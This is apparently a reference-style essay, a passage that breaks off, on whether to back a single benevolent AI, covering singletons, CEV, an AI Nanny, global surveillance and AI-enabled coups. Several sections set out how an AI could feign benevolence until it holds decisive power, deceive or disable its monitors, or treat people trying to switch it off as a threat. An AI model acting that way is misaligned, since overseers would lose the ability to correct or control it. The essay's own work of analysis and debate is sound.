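# A single benevolent AI or a state-built AI: central control, rival builders and the risk of a global police state

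## The choice, the possible builders and the terms

Since the early 2000s, some AI researchers and philosophers have argued that one very powerful AI could end arms races and protect humanity from other disasters that rival states cannot prevent. It would have to be a *benevolent AI*, one that acts for the good of people in general and not only for its builder or owner. Others fear that an AI strong enough to stop every arms race would also be strong enough to keep its owner in power, and that the owner might be an army, a company or a foreign government.

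An independent group might ask someone with money or skill to help it build a benevolent AI. That person's own army may also be building an AI, as may a foreign government, and neither reports its progress. With help, the group might finish first. But helping might also push the group into haste, or produce methods that the army or the foreign government then steals, and the person cannot be sure that the group means what it promises. Refusing would not stop the army or the foreign government.

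Versions of this choice are about 25 years old. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), written for the Singularity Institute, a small private research body in the United States, described a design for a benevolent AI. In *so much for the three laws of robotics…* (2009), a blogger at World of Weird Things doubted that friendliness would be the funders' main concern, because defence agencies funded much of the research and AI was most likely to be used in military campaigns. A commenter on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a forum post about strategy, instead recommended that military development come before commercial and academic development where possible.

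The possible builders now include large companies. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a private company, a project led by one government, and an international consortium of governments. These categories can merge. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* describes a secret project in which only company leaders and a few people from the US executive branch would read the safety reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. It would be hard to say whether a company or a state had built that AI.

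### Three separate questions

People arguing about the choice often treat three questions as one: how many powers there will be at the top of the world order, who builds the AI, and whom or what the AI obeys. It isn't safe to infer a tyrant from the term "military AI" or good intentions from the word "independent", though people tend to do both.

A state-built AI could also be benevolent, for example if a democratic government instructed it to protect the rights of people in every country, including the government's opponents. A private group could build an AI that carries out any order and sell it to a dictator. If twenty governments each owned an AI that obeyed the ruler, all twenty countries might be police states even though no single power ruled the world. A federation of all countries under an elected parliament would put a single power over the world without any advanced AI.

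Obedience is the hardest of these matters for an outsider to check. Satellite pictures and budgets may show who is building an AI but not what its instructions are, and a group that fears competitors has a reason to hide those instructions even when they are good.

Researchers call an AI *aligned* if it pursues the goals its builders intended. Those goals can still be bad, and an aligned AI working for the secret police would make them more effective. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026) notes that authoritarian regimes have needed large, obedient bureaucracies. In East Germany, one percent of the population served as informants, in addition to the full-time staff of the Stasi, the state security service. An AI bureaucracy would obey whoever controls the training or prompting of its models.

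An AI might also obey no particular person. Yudkowsky argued in *What I Think, If Not Why* that the builders of a friendly AI should not give it a list of things they favour, such as libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. His own proposal, set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) and known as CEV, was that the AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. The builders would supply only a procedure for working out those wishes, which would then become the AI's goals. In principle this keeps the builders' tastes out of the result, which is why it appeals to people who distrust every possible builder.

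LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* names two main problems with the proposal: such a program would be very hard to write, and human values may not converge even after much thought. It adds that Yudkowsky considered his text on it obsolete almost at once, partly because he had confused CEV as a starting procedure with CEV as a description of a pleasant world to live in. CEV also leaves its builders with considerable power, since they must write the procedure and decide whose wishes go into it.

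### What a singleton is

The term *singleton* comes from Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) and means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. By this definition, no singleton exists today. The United States can deter most attacks on itself but does not set taxes in China, and the United Nations has neither power.

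Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows for a moral code that spreads because its followers favour one another, until everyone finds it prudent to join. A singleton might contain many independent people and groups with conflicting goals, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify, however, if independent space colonies were within reach.

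The word "singleton" is neutral. Bostrom counts an end to arms races among a singleton's advantages and the risk of one bad government for a whole civilisation among its disadvantages. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

A *global police state*, the case that critics fear most, is a worldwide government that rules by surveillance and force and that its subjects cannot remove. Bostrom's world dictatorship could easily be one, but his democratic republic would not. *Lock-in* means a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that people can no longer undo. Bostrom thought a singleton might reach it if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challengers from ever emerging. Good intentions don't prevent lock-in, because a generous but mistaken set of values could become permanent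 in the same way as a cruel one.

Two further terms describe situations that fall short of a singleton. *Power concentration* occurs when one person or a small group gathers decisive power, which can happen within a single country. Under a *centralised project*, only one organisation in a country or alliance may train the most advanced AI. A country with such a project could remain one power among several, although the project would be an obvious place for power to concentrate.

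### Whether one project could get far ahead

*AGI* (artificial general intelligence) is an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, and *superintelligence* is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. The fear of the wrong builder and the hope for the right one both rest on the assumption that the first project to build AGI might go on to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and power large enough to allow complete control of the world.

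Shulman (2011) explained why ordinary military AI would not produce such a lead. Drones give an edge, but a state that lags slightly behind can still deter or defend with older weapons, including nuclear ones. The danger comes from AI that greatly speeds up the development of new capabilities of every kind. Once an AI can do the work of AI researchers, it can help build a better AI, which does the research even faster. This loop is usually called an *intelligence explosion*.

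A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. Suppose one project is six months ahead of another. At today's pace, a lead that size rarely decides anything between great powers. But if AI researchers made the leader's progress twenty times faster, the leader would make ten years of progress at the old pace in those six months. The follower would then face an opponent with weapons and defences a decade newer than its own.

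In Forethought's scenario, the project's governing board would by default have the final say over which rules the AGI follows. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop competitors by sabotage, persuasion or force. The project itself would decide whether to hand power back. Forethought calls this scenario speculative and says it depends on how fast progress becomes, how long the fast period lasts and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers.

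Each of those can fail. Progress may run into bottlenecks, competitors may catch up, and real-world effects may come slowly. A government could take over a company that was growing too strong, since the government starts with far more force and can watch what the company does. Other countries could threaten a leading government with war, or withhold parts needed to make computer chips, until it shared its *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Anyone who stole the weights would close much of the gap at once. The disagreement is old, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) covers it at book length ("foom" is slang for a very fast intelligence explosion).

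Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that the leading US companies are usually at most a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This is one competitor's estimate, and it fits his remark about a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Such short leads make it hard to predict who will be first, but one builder could still gain a decisive lead later, because in an intelligence explosion a few months could be enough.

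Whether one project will pull far ahead matters a great deal to anyone who could give money or skill to the independent group. If one will, helping the group might decide who controls the world. If none will, the group becomes one more competitor among many, and the value of helping it depends on how it acts alongside the others.

### The position in late 2026

The question has become pressing because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used the term *recursive self-improvement* for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and stated: "We are not there yet." On 5 November METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier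 rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but called that share very uncertain and warned that the benchmarks cover easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the gain. Outsiders cannot verify much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its expectations of future models and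 judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. On 17 November Anthropic's rival OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on its new models. The report states, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. People still direct the research at Anthropic, and a doubling is far smaller than the twentyfold speed-up in the invented example. But AI has begun to speed up its own development, which a decisive lead would depend on, at companies that governments can pressure or take over.

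### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice, and they differ in what they can establish. Philosophical arguments show what follows from their premises, so they are only as good as those premises. Strategic analysis predicts what rivals would probably do if each understood its own interests, but real governments do not always understand theirs. Historical cases show what resulted from actual monopolies of power, though those rulers depended on human soldiers and clerks who could refuse orders. Studies measuring how governments use AI for surveillance cover systems much weaker than AGI. Records of disputes between governments and AI developers show who gave way and under what pressure, but only while the stakes were still limited.

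Nobody has ever observed a singleton, benevolent or otherwise, so the evidence from tests, surveys and calculations has to be extrapolated. Tests of existing AI models can show whom a model obeys in the laboratory, but a more capable successor may behave differently. Surveys record what the public and experts believe, though an expert's belief may deserve only a little more weight than anyone else's on a matter without precedent. Calculation cannot improve guesses about the unknown builder, but it can turn them into a recommendation and show which guess the recommendation depends on.

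## The argument for a single benevolent AI, and the objections

The case for a single benevolent AI starts from problems that independent powers may be unable to solve even when they all want to. Bostrom names four: arms races, a race to colonise space, extreme inequality and harmful evolutionary pressure. He thinks any singleton, whether a machine or a parliament, could solve them because it could set rules for everyone that no outside power could break.

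### Four problems that rival powers may not solve

An arms race can start between two countries even if both would prefer to disarm. Each is in danger if it disarms alone, and each gains an advantage if it secretly keeps its weapons while the other disarms. Arming is therefore the safer choice whatever the other side does, so both countries arm and end up poorer and less safe than if they had kept a promise to disarm. A singleton has no rival at its own level to fear, so it can stop arming.

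The Cold War fits this pattern, though not perfectly. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 70,000 nuclear warheads between them in 1986. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), estimates that scrapping all or most nuclear weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. He cites an analysis of near misses that put the chance of avoiding a nuclear war at less than 50%. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, believe the risk of nuclear war was always very low. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, partly because of treaties that no world government enforced. Rivals can evidently keep a danger they all acknowledge within limits, even if they fail to remove it for decades.

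AI development could produce the same kind of trap. Bostrom points out that a leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. A singleton would end that race, but if the singleton is to be an AI, someone has to win the race first.

A race to colonise space could waste its unowned resources, which Bostrom calls the cosmic commons. Settlers who stopped to use them carefully would fall behind settlers who used everything they had to reach the next star first. The economist Robin Hanson built a model in 1998 that predicts this outcome unless a singleton prevents it. The singleton would have to allocate territory before the settlers left, since independent colonies could later defy it. This is the most distant of the four problems, and it gives little reason to hurry now.

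One state, group or person might gain a decisive technological lead, for example through superintelligence, and use it to harm everyone else or take an enormous share of the world's wealth. To stop this, independent powers would have to notice the lead and agree to act in time, but each would be tempted to seek such a lead for itself. An existing singleton could forbid the attempt and share the benefits more fairly. But if a small group creates the singleton by building the first superintelligence, that group has the decisive lead, and everyone else's safety depends on whether its AI is benevolent.

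Competition also changes the makeup of a population. Suppose half of a population of digital minds spends part of its income on art and friendship and grows by 2% a year, while the other half spends everything on growth and grows by 3%. After 500 years the second half outnumbers the first by about 130 to one, even if nobody wanted that. Bostrom sees no firm reason to expect evolutionary pressure always to lead to good outcomes. A country that taxed growth to protect the first half would fall behind countries that did not. A singleton could change the conditions that determine who multiplies, because it would have no competitors to fall behind.

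### When a small group could destroy a civilisation

A more urgent argument concerns dangerous inventions. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since a technology can't be uninvented. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

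His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, an atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the easier method secret for long, because warning his colleagues would have spread the idea and others would have discovered it anyway. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs, and many cities would have been destroyed.

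Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives vary so widely that some people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

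Easily made bombs are only one kind of vulnerability. A technology might give states a strong reason to attack, for instance if striking first in a nuclear war could safely destroy all the enemy's weapons. It might give many people a reason to do slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming. Or it might carry a danger that everyone overlooks. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield six megatons, but it yielded fifteen because a form of lithium they had assumed to be inert added to the explosion. A singleton could make mistakes like that too, so it offers little protection against them.

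Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He rejects a complete halt to technological progress as unrealistic and catastrophic in itself, though he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He also argues that changing people's motives would achieve little if mass destruction were easy. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction whatever the punishment, which in a world of eight billion means more than 8,000 people. Halving their number would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a disaster. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere across four powers of ten, halving the number of people willing to act lowers it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, and so prevents disaster in about 7.5% of cases.

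Some dangers would require both preventive policing and global governance. If one release of a home-made virus could kill billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, would endanger all the others. Police in the other countries could not solve this, so a global authority would have to compel it to monitor them.

To show how intensive the policing might be, Bostrom imagines that everyone has to wear a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. AI programs interpret the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. Such a system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. A government could therefore build the system early and leave most of it switched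 off. Bostrom admits that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government might switch it on for its own purposes. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use might reduce the risk, but he leaves open whether that would work.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and does not conclude that anyone should build this system. He claims only that the hypothesis provides one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and pointed to the drawbacks of relying too much on governance. Vaccines and protective equipment might also defeat an engineered virus without mass surveillance, if they were cheap enough and arrived in time.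 Bostrom's definition excludes such cases, because a technology is a black ball only if it causes devastation by default. No one knows how many real technologies would meet that definition.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't show that the guardian should be a benevolent AI. Bostrom says that, as far as this argument goes, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would be satisfactory in theory. Someone deciding whether to help build a benevolent AI needs a further reason to think it would be a better guardian than a superpower.

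### Guardians with limited powers

One possible argument for a single AI is that it could protect people while interfering less in their lives. In his 2004 text on CEV, Yudkowsky suggested that a world run according to humanity's wishes might have a few universal background rules that people could learn, and would not manage every detail of their lives. He meant rules that work like laws of nature, not legal regulations. His example of an existing background rule is ageing, which he would like to abolish. A new rule might make it impossible to detonate a nuclear weapon in a city but leave marriages, businesses and elections alone.

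Yudkowsky did not want these rules in the AI's first design. He wrote that they were guesses, and that removing them would be harder than adding them later. Light rules would also require a very powerful ruler. An AI that could change what is physically possible for eight billion people would be far stronger than any existing government, even if people hardly noticed it.

The AI researcher Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a guardian with less intelligence and a fixed term of office. Government regulators were already too slow to keep up with technology, he argued, and nobody knew how to build a superintelligence that would reliably remain friendly. His AI Nanny would be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its goals would include:

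- preventing technologies that threatened its work;
- helping to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods;
- avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- listening to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals;
- handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

It would also have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence.

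Goertzel's argument has five premises: (1) nobody can halt the advance of technology; (2) individuals will be able to do more and more damage with fewer resources; (3) humans will become less and less able to monitor the danger; (4) an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that would reliably produce a good long-term future; and (5) a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. He calls the first four likely but not certain, and the fifth a value judgment.

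The most direct objection is to the claim that a nanny would be easier to build. In a paper summarised in LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly AI. Goertzel considers it implausible that the nanny could be the harder project, because an AI that keeps rewriting itself must preserve its goals through every change. He is probably right that restricting self-modification removes one serious difficulty. But the nanny would still have to judge correctly what a strong majority would oppose, for up to two centuries, while controlling much of the world's machinery. A mistake in that judgement could be disastrous even if the AI never improved itself.

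Installing the nanny would also be a political problem. Goertzel accepts that either one party would have to impose it without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. The time limit is optional. His later journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny designed to prevent superintelligence forever, which would be a deliberate form of lock-in.

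Another variant is a state-built guardian that does not need general intelligence. The intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most likely the United States or China, would combine many narrow AI systems, each good at a task such as codebreaking, military planning or analysing surveillance data. The service would use them to gain a decisive strategic advantage and then police the world for unauthorised AGI projects. Such systems do not improve themselves, so people could monitor and correct them more easily than they could a superintelligence. But nothing in the plan makes the guardian benevolent. The officials giving the orders would hold the power, and a corrupt government or a few individuals could turn the system to their own ends. The service's lead might last less than a year, and the service might not know it had one unless it already knew its rivals' secrets. The plan also depends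 on narrow systems giving this advantage before anyone builds AGI, which looks less likely now that general-purpose models do part of the research on their successors.

### Whose values the AI would follow

CEV is the most detailed attempt to say what a benevolent AI should do without letting its builders decide. Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, so an AI that only obeyed his decisions would give him an empty box.

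To find Fred's volition on harder questions, the AI would start with a detailed model of his mind and estimate what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. The AI would not count the killing as part of his volition, because the person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by it. Since people influence one another, the AI would also estimate how their views would develop together rather than in isolation.

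The AI would have to measure how each estimate could go wrong. Yudkowsky uses *spread* for the unpredictability of what someone would want and *muddle* for contradictions in it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is today. If Fred would agree as soon as someone told him about box B, the distance is short. If he could not understand the conclusion, the distance is long, and the AI should be much more cautious about acting on it.

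The AI would then look for *coherence*, meaning wishes that many people share strongly and clearly and that others do not strongly oppose. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something would require less agreement than steering everyone towards a particular future. If the result was too chaotic to interpret, the AI should stop safely and visibly instead of guessing. Yudkowsky later doubted whether the first design should include these rules on influence, because a constant need for compromise could make it hard to replace the builders' original procedure with a better one.

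That replacement was the plan's main purpose. Humanity's extrapolated wishes might replace the first procedure with a constitution, a legislature, another AI or nothing at all. Yudkowsky thought the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. They could shut the project down before the final launch but could not steer it towards results they liked. If the first version failed, he would allow them about three attempts with different procedures. With many more, they could keep trying until they got an answer they liked, which would be a hidden way of choosing it themselves.

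He also wanted to remove the motive for people to fight over the first design. Suppose al-Qaeda programmers are skilled enough to align a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They consider what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building one. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless because he would refuse. They would do better to tell him not to trust his present opinions, to extrapolate what he would think if he knew more, and to include everyone in the world in the calculation. The American would give them the same advice, so each side has a reason to follow it. An imaginary builder called Dennis, who thinks he should own the world, would object, but nobody else has a reason to recommend Dennis's rule.

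This argument works well for builders who doubt themselves. Yudkowsky excludes people like Dennis from it and admits he doesn't know whether even the remaining builders would have anything to fight over. A ruler who wants power, or who is certain his doctrine is true, still has good reason to fight. Two cautious groups might also distrust each other. Each might say it was using CEV, but neither could easily check the other's code, so the group that finished second would have to hope the first had told the truth.

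### A bad singleton has no outside rival

Bostrom himself gives the best-known objection to a singleton. When one state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, invade it or give its people a model for reform. Some of its citizens can leave, and ideas can come in from abroad. If a singleton goes bad, all these protections disappear. Its victims have nowhere to go and may never see that a better system is possible. The economist Bryan Caplan has raised a similar objection to world government.

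Bostrom replies that a singleton may contain great diversity, and a good one might deliberately keep different societies in different regions. If one region's economic policy failed, comparison with the others would make the failure obvious. A machine singleton might use evolutionary methods to increase variety. He also warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and inefficient as a large bureaucracy.

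Diversity of this kind would help a good singleton discover its mistakes. It is much weaker protection against a singleton that goes bad, because the regions would depend on the same power they might need to resist. A state can arm itself or form an alliance when a neighbour turns hostile, but a region inside a singleton could do neither if the central power decided to abolish it, since a singleton can by definition suppress internal threats. Bostrom claims only that diversity can reduce the danger.

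Refusing to create a singleton is also risky. The nuclear arms race put the whole northern hemisphere at risk, and more destructive weapons could give humanity no chance to learn from a mistake. Bostrom notes that creating a singleton by force could be harmful and dangerous when opponents have significant power, but that trying to prevent one can be too in some situations. How the two dangers compare depends partly on whether people could undo the result, since a bad singleton might last forever, while a bad treaty between independent states can collapse.

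### Nobody can verify benevolence in advance

Until it has decisive power, an AI that is only pretending to be benevolent has the same reasons to cooperate with people as one that is benevolent. Builders can watch an AI behave well for years without learning what it would do once nobody could stop it. An AI that means well but misunderstands what people want may be just as hard to detect as one that is pretending. Tests of today's models, covered in a later section, face the same difficulty.

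Yudkowsky's general rule was not to trust any part of an AI until its builders had seen it work better than they could. He considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the future the AI predicted and answer only yes or no. The judge might reject a good future because it was unfamiliar. He pointed out that Americans of 1800 would have found much of the America of 2000 horrifying, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The judge would also depend on the AI for an accurate picture of what was coming. The procedure would make a mistake less likely, but the programmers would have no special role after a yes and so no way to reverse one.

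Goertzel proposes that people observe how the AI nanny behaves before giving it too much power. He also rejects the idea that an AI would become a tyrant as a human ruler might. He argues that power corrupts humans because of their psychology, which not every intelligent system shares, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to replace them with greed.

Even an AI without greed could seek control. If its goal is to prevent dangerous technology for 200 years, it can do so more reliably with more cameras and robots and with fewer people able to interfere. Goertzel replies that the standard argument about AI systems seeking power applies mainly to systems competing with others of similar strength, and that his nanny would have no equals. But the nanny would have to stop equals from emerging, and it could treat people trying to switch it off as a threat to its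 mission. Goertzel concedes that it might misinterpret its goals, including the goal of listening to people who point out such mistakes. He says that the plan carries risks and should be compared with the alternatives. Anyone choosing whether to help therefore has reason to demand evidence about this particular AI, because its builders' good intentions do not show that they have succeeded.

### Human wishes may not converge

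CEV gives an AI nothing to act on if people would still disagree after learning more and thinking longer. Yudkowsky expects some disagreements to disappear because they rest on factual errors, poor reasoning or impulses that people would prefer not to have. He adds that opposing hatreds, such as those between Israelis and Palestinians, tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who cared about everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, reinforce each other. There is little evidence for this hopeful view. People may also disagree because they value different things, such as liberty and obedience to God, and more knowledge may not settle those disagreements.

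His better reply is that CEV may need very little agreement. He describes its task as emergency first aid, in which the AI would deal with a few dangers and leave the rest of the future to people. Almost everyone might agree that nobody should release a virus that kills billions, even if they never agreed about religion or property. If humanity turned out to want nothing coherent, the AI should report this and stop. Stopping would be honest, but the next builder, who might have fewer scruples, would then be free to make its own AI.

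Agreement could be dangerous too. Yudkowsky imagined that 80% of people remained selfish even after extrapolation. They might allow anyone with enough computing power to create conscious beings and torture them, or they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He called this a real possibility. He still refused to build a list of inalienable rights into the initial procedure, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on the world, and he expected to get at least three out of ten such rights wrong. He guessed that humanity would add a bill of rights itself. If it did not, the only remaining protection would be the Last Judge.

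A design that extrapolated each person's wishes separately would avoid this tyranny of the majority. Yudkowsky rejected it as a starting point because people could move from a collective procedure to an individual one later, but not the other way round. Someone would also have to decide in advance who counts as an individual and what happens when wishes conflict, and any mistake in those rules would be permanent. Starting with a collective procedure does keep more options open, but a minority's protection would then depend on the majority choosing to switch.

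### A benevolent master is still a master

Even if all these problems were solved and the AI were wise, kind and accurate, the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom suggests that people would still be unfree. He understands freedom as *non-domination*, so a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if they never do. A slave with a gentle master may live comfortably, but only as long as the master allows it. Similarly, everyone on Earth might live well under a benevolent AI but have no protection if it stopped being benevolent.

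The objection applies to the takeover as well as to the rule that follows. If one project suddenly gains enough power to overrule every government, it deprives everyone else of a say, even if they are grateful afterwards. An international coalition acting with the consent of its members' citizens would be easier to justify. But the few months of an intelligence explosion might not be long enough to obtain that consent.

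Goertzel, who describes himself as a rebel and a nonconformist, takes this concern seriously. He compares the AI Nanny to government, which he finds offensive but necessary because armed gangs would otherwise impose something worse. The comparison partly supports his case, since most people accept a government that can use force against them. But citizens of a democracy can vote a government out and challenge it in court. People under the AI Nanny could ask it to reconsider how it understood its goals, but they could not dismiss it before its term ended.

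Yudkowsky replies that under CEV humanity would never hand its destiny to an outside god, because the AI would act on people's own wishes. As people became wiser, their actual decisions would come closer to their extrapolated ones, and eventually direct voting could take over. Until then, an individual would have almost no way to challenge a decision made in her name. Yudkowsky thought the AI would harm people by arguing with them or revealing its reasoning, and that silence might be a suitable response to someone who disagreed. In Pettit's view, the ability to contest power is a large part of what separates a citizen from a well-treated subject.

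The non-domination objection does not rule out every singleton, since a democratic world republic could give its citizens elections, courts and the right to change its constitution. The objection is strongest against a guardian that nobody can overrule. Defenders want the guardian to be hard to overrule because a terrorist or a would-be dictator might otherwise disable it, so any design has to trade some protection against domination for protection against sabotage. The more likely someone thinks extinction is without a guardian, the more reason they have to accept one that they cannot overrule.

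### Whether decentralised safeguards could do the same work

The world might be protected without any one party in control if many parties could watch and restrain one another. A speaker at the Singularity Summit in September 2007, in a talk published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, called on governments and cyber-security firms to develop detectors and countermeasures against dangerous machine minds, building on the networks that already responded to computer viruses. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann for the Foresight Institute in California, sets out a fuller alternative.

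They distinguish three styles of monitoring. The first is surveillance from above, which they say tends to lead to abuse. The second also lets citizens watch officials, which limits abuse but destroys privacy. They prefer the third, an automatic network that reveals information to humans only when someone crosses a line everyone agreed on beforehand. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, tried an early version called ThinThread, which kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The programme ended shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a similar system without those protections eventually replaced it, which shows that officials could discard the safeguards.

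To make that harder, the network would consist of many watchers that also watched one another. If one malfunctioned or broke the rules, the others would act against it early. The designers would publish the plans, and all parties would deploy the system at the same time so that nobody gained a head start. Peterson and colleagues think this may be possible for advanced nanotechnology, the precise control of matter at the atomic level, because engineers will be able to simulate the machines well before they can build them. That would give them time to design defences.

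They also question the need to design a set of values for the world. Civilisation already combines human and machine intelligence on a vast scale, they argue, and voluntary exchange tends, imperfectly, to produce changes that benefit some people without harming others. They would strengthen this process rather than replace it with an AI's goals. They recognise that it might fail people whose labour had lost its economic value, and they suggest gradually giving everyone tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. But voluntary exchange does little to stop someone who wants to release a virus, so their plan still needs the watchers.

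Peterson and colleagues concede that the completed network would have "an effective monopoly of force". It might even count as a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, since his definition includes a code that its followers enforce on one another. But no single person, government or machine could redirect it. The network would therefore protect better against a single ruler than against a bad world order, because a majority of the watchers could still enforce bad rules.

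Mutual watching also works only while the watchers remain roughly equal. If one AI improved itself much faster than the rest, it might disable or deceive them before they could respond. The plan is therefore most attractive when no project gains a decisive lead, which is also when a single dominant AI is hardest to create. The network would have to catch almost every attempt to use a technology that lets one person kill billions. Peterson and colleagues themselves cite the illegal drug trade as proof that present surveillance cannot stop even a very large criminal business.

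The immediate obstacle is computer security, since an attacker could take over the watchers and use them. Peterson and colleagues say that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. But an industry worth trillions of dollars is built on insecure software that nobody can easily replace all at once. They propose letting secure systems grow alongside the old ones, much as personal computers first complemented mainframes and then displaced them. They doubt a major attack would speed this up, because frightened governments and companies would probably spend more on familiar methods that do not work.

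## How a state with advanced AI could seize and keep total power

A ruler who wants to arrest a million people needs soldiers to obey him, officials to keep the lists and informers to supply the names. Any of them can refuse, warn the victims or change sides, so even a dictator has to keep many people loyal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this dependence. Once machines can do the work of soldiers, civil servants and engineers, a small group or even one person could take over a country, including an established democracy, without winning over anyone else.

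The argument, published in April 2025, concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can also control robots. AI was far from this level at the time. But a plotter would not have to wait until machines had replaced the whole army. Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough where the plotters could stop other units from intervening. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter with robot battalions would not have to overcome that loyalty in his own troops, though he would still have to stop human units from intervening.

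### Three routes to a coup

The most overt route is to give a leader AI systems that obey him instead of the law. Forethought describes an army that buys robot soldiers in a hurry because tensions with a rival power are rising. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow his orders. The builders train them to follow both his orders and the law, but never specify which takes priority. In some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order, perhaps to surround the parliament, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

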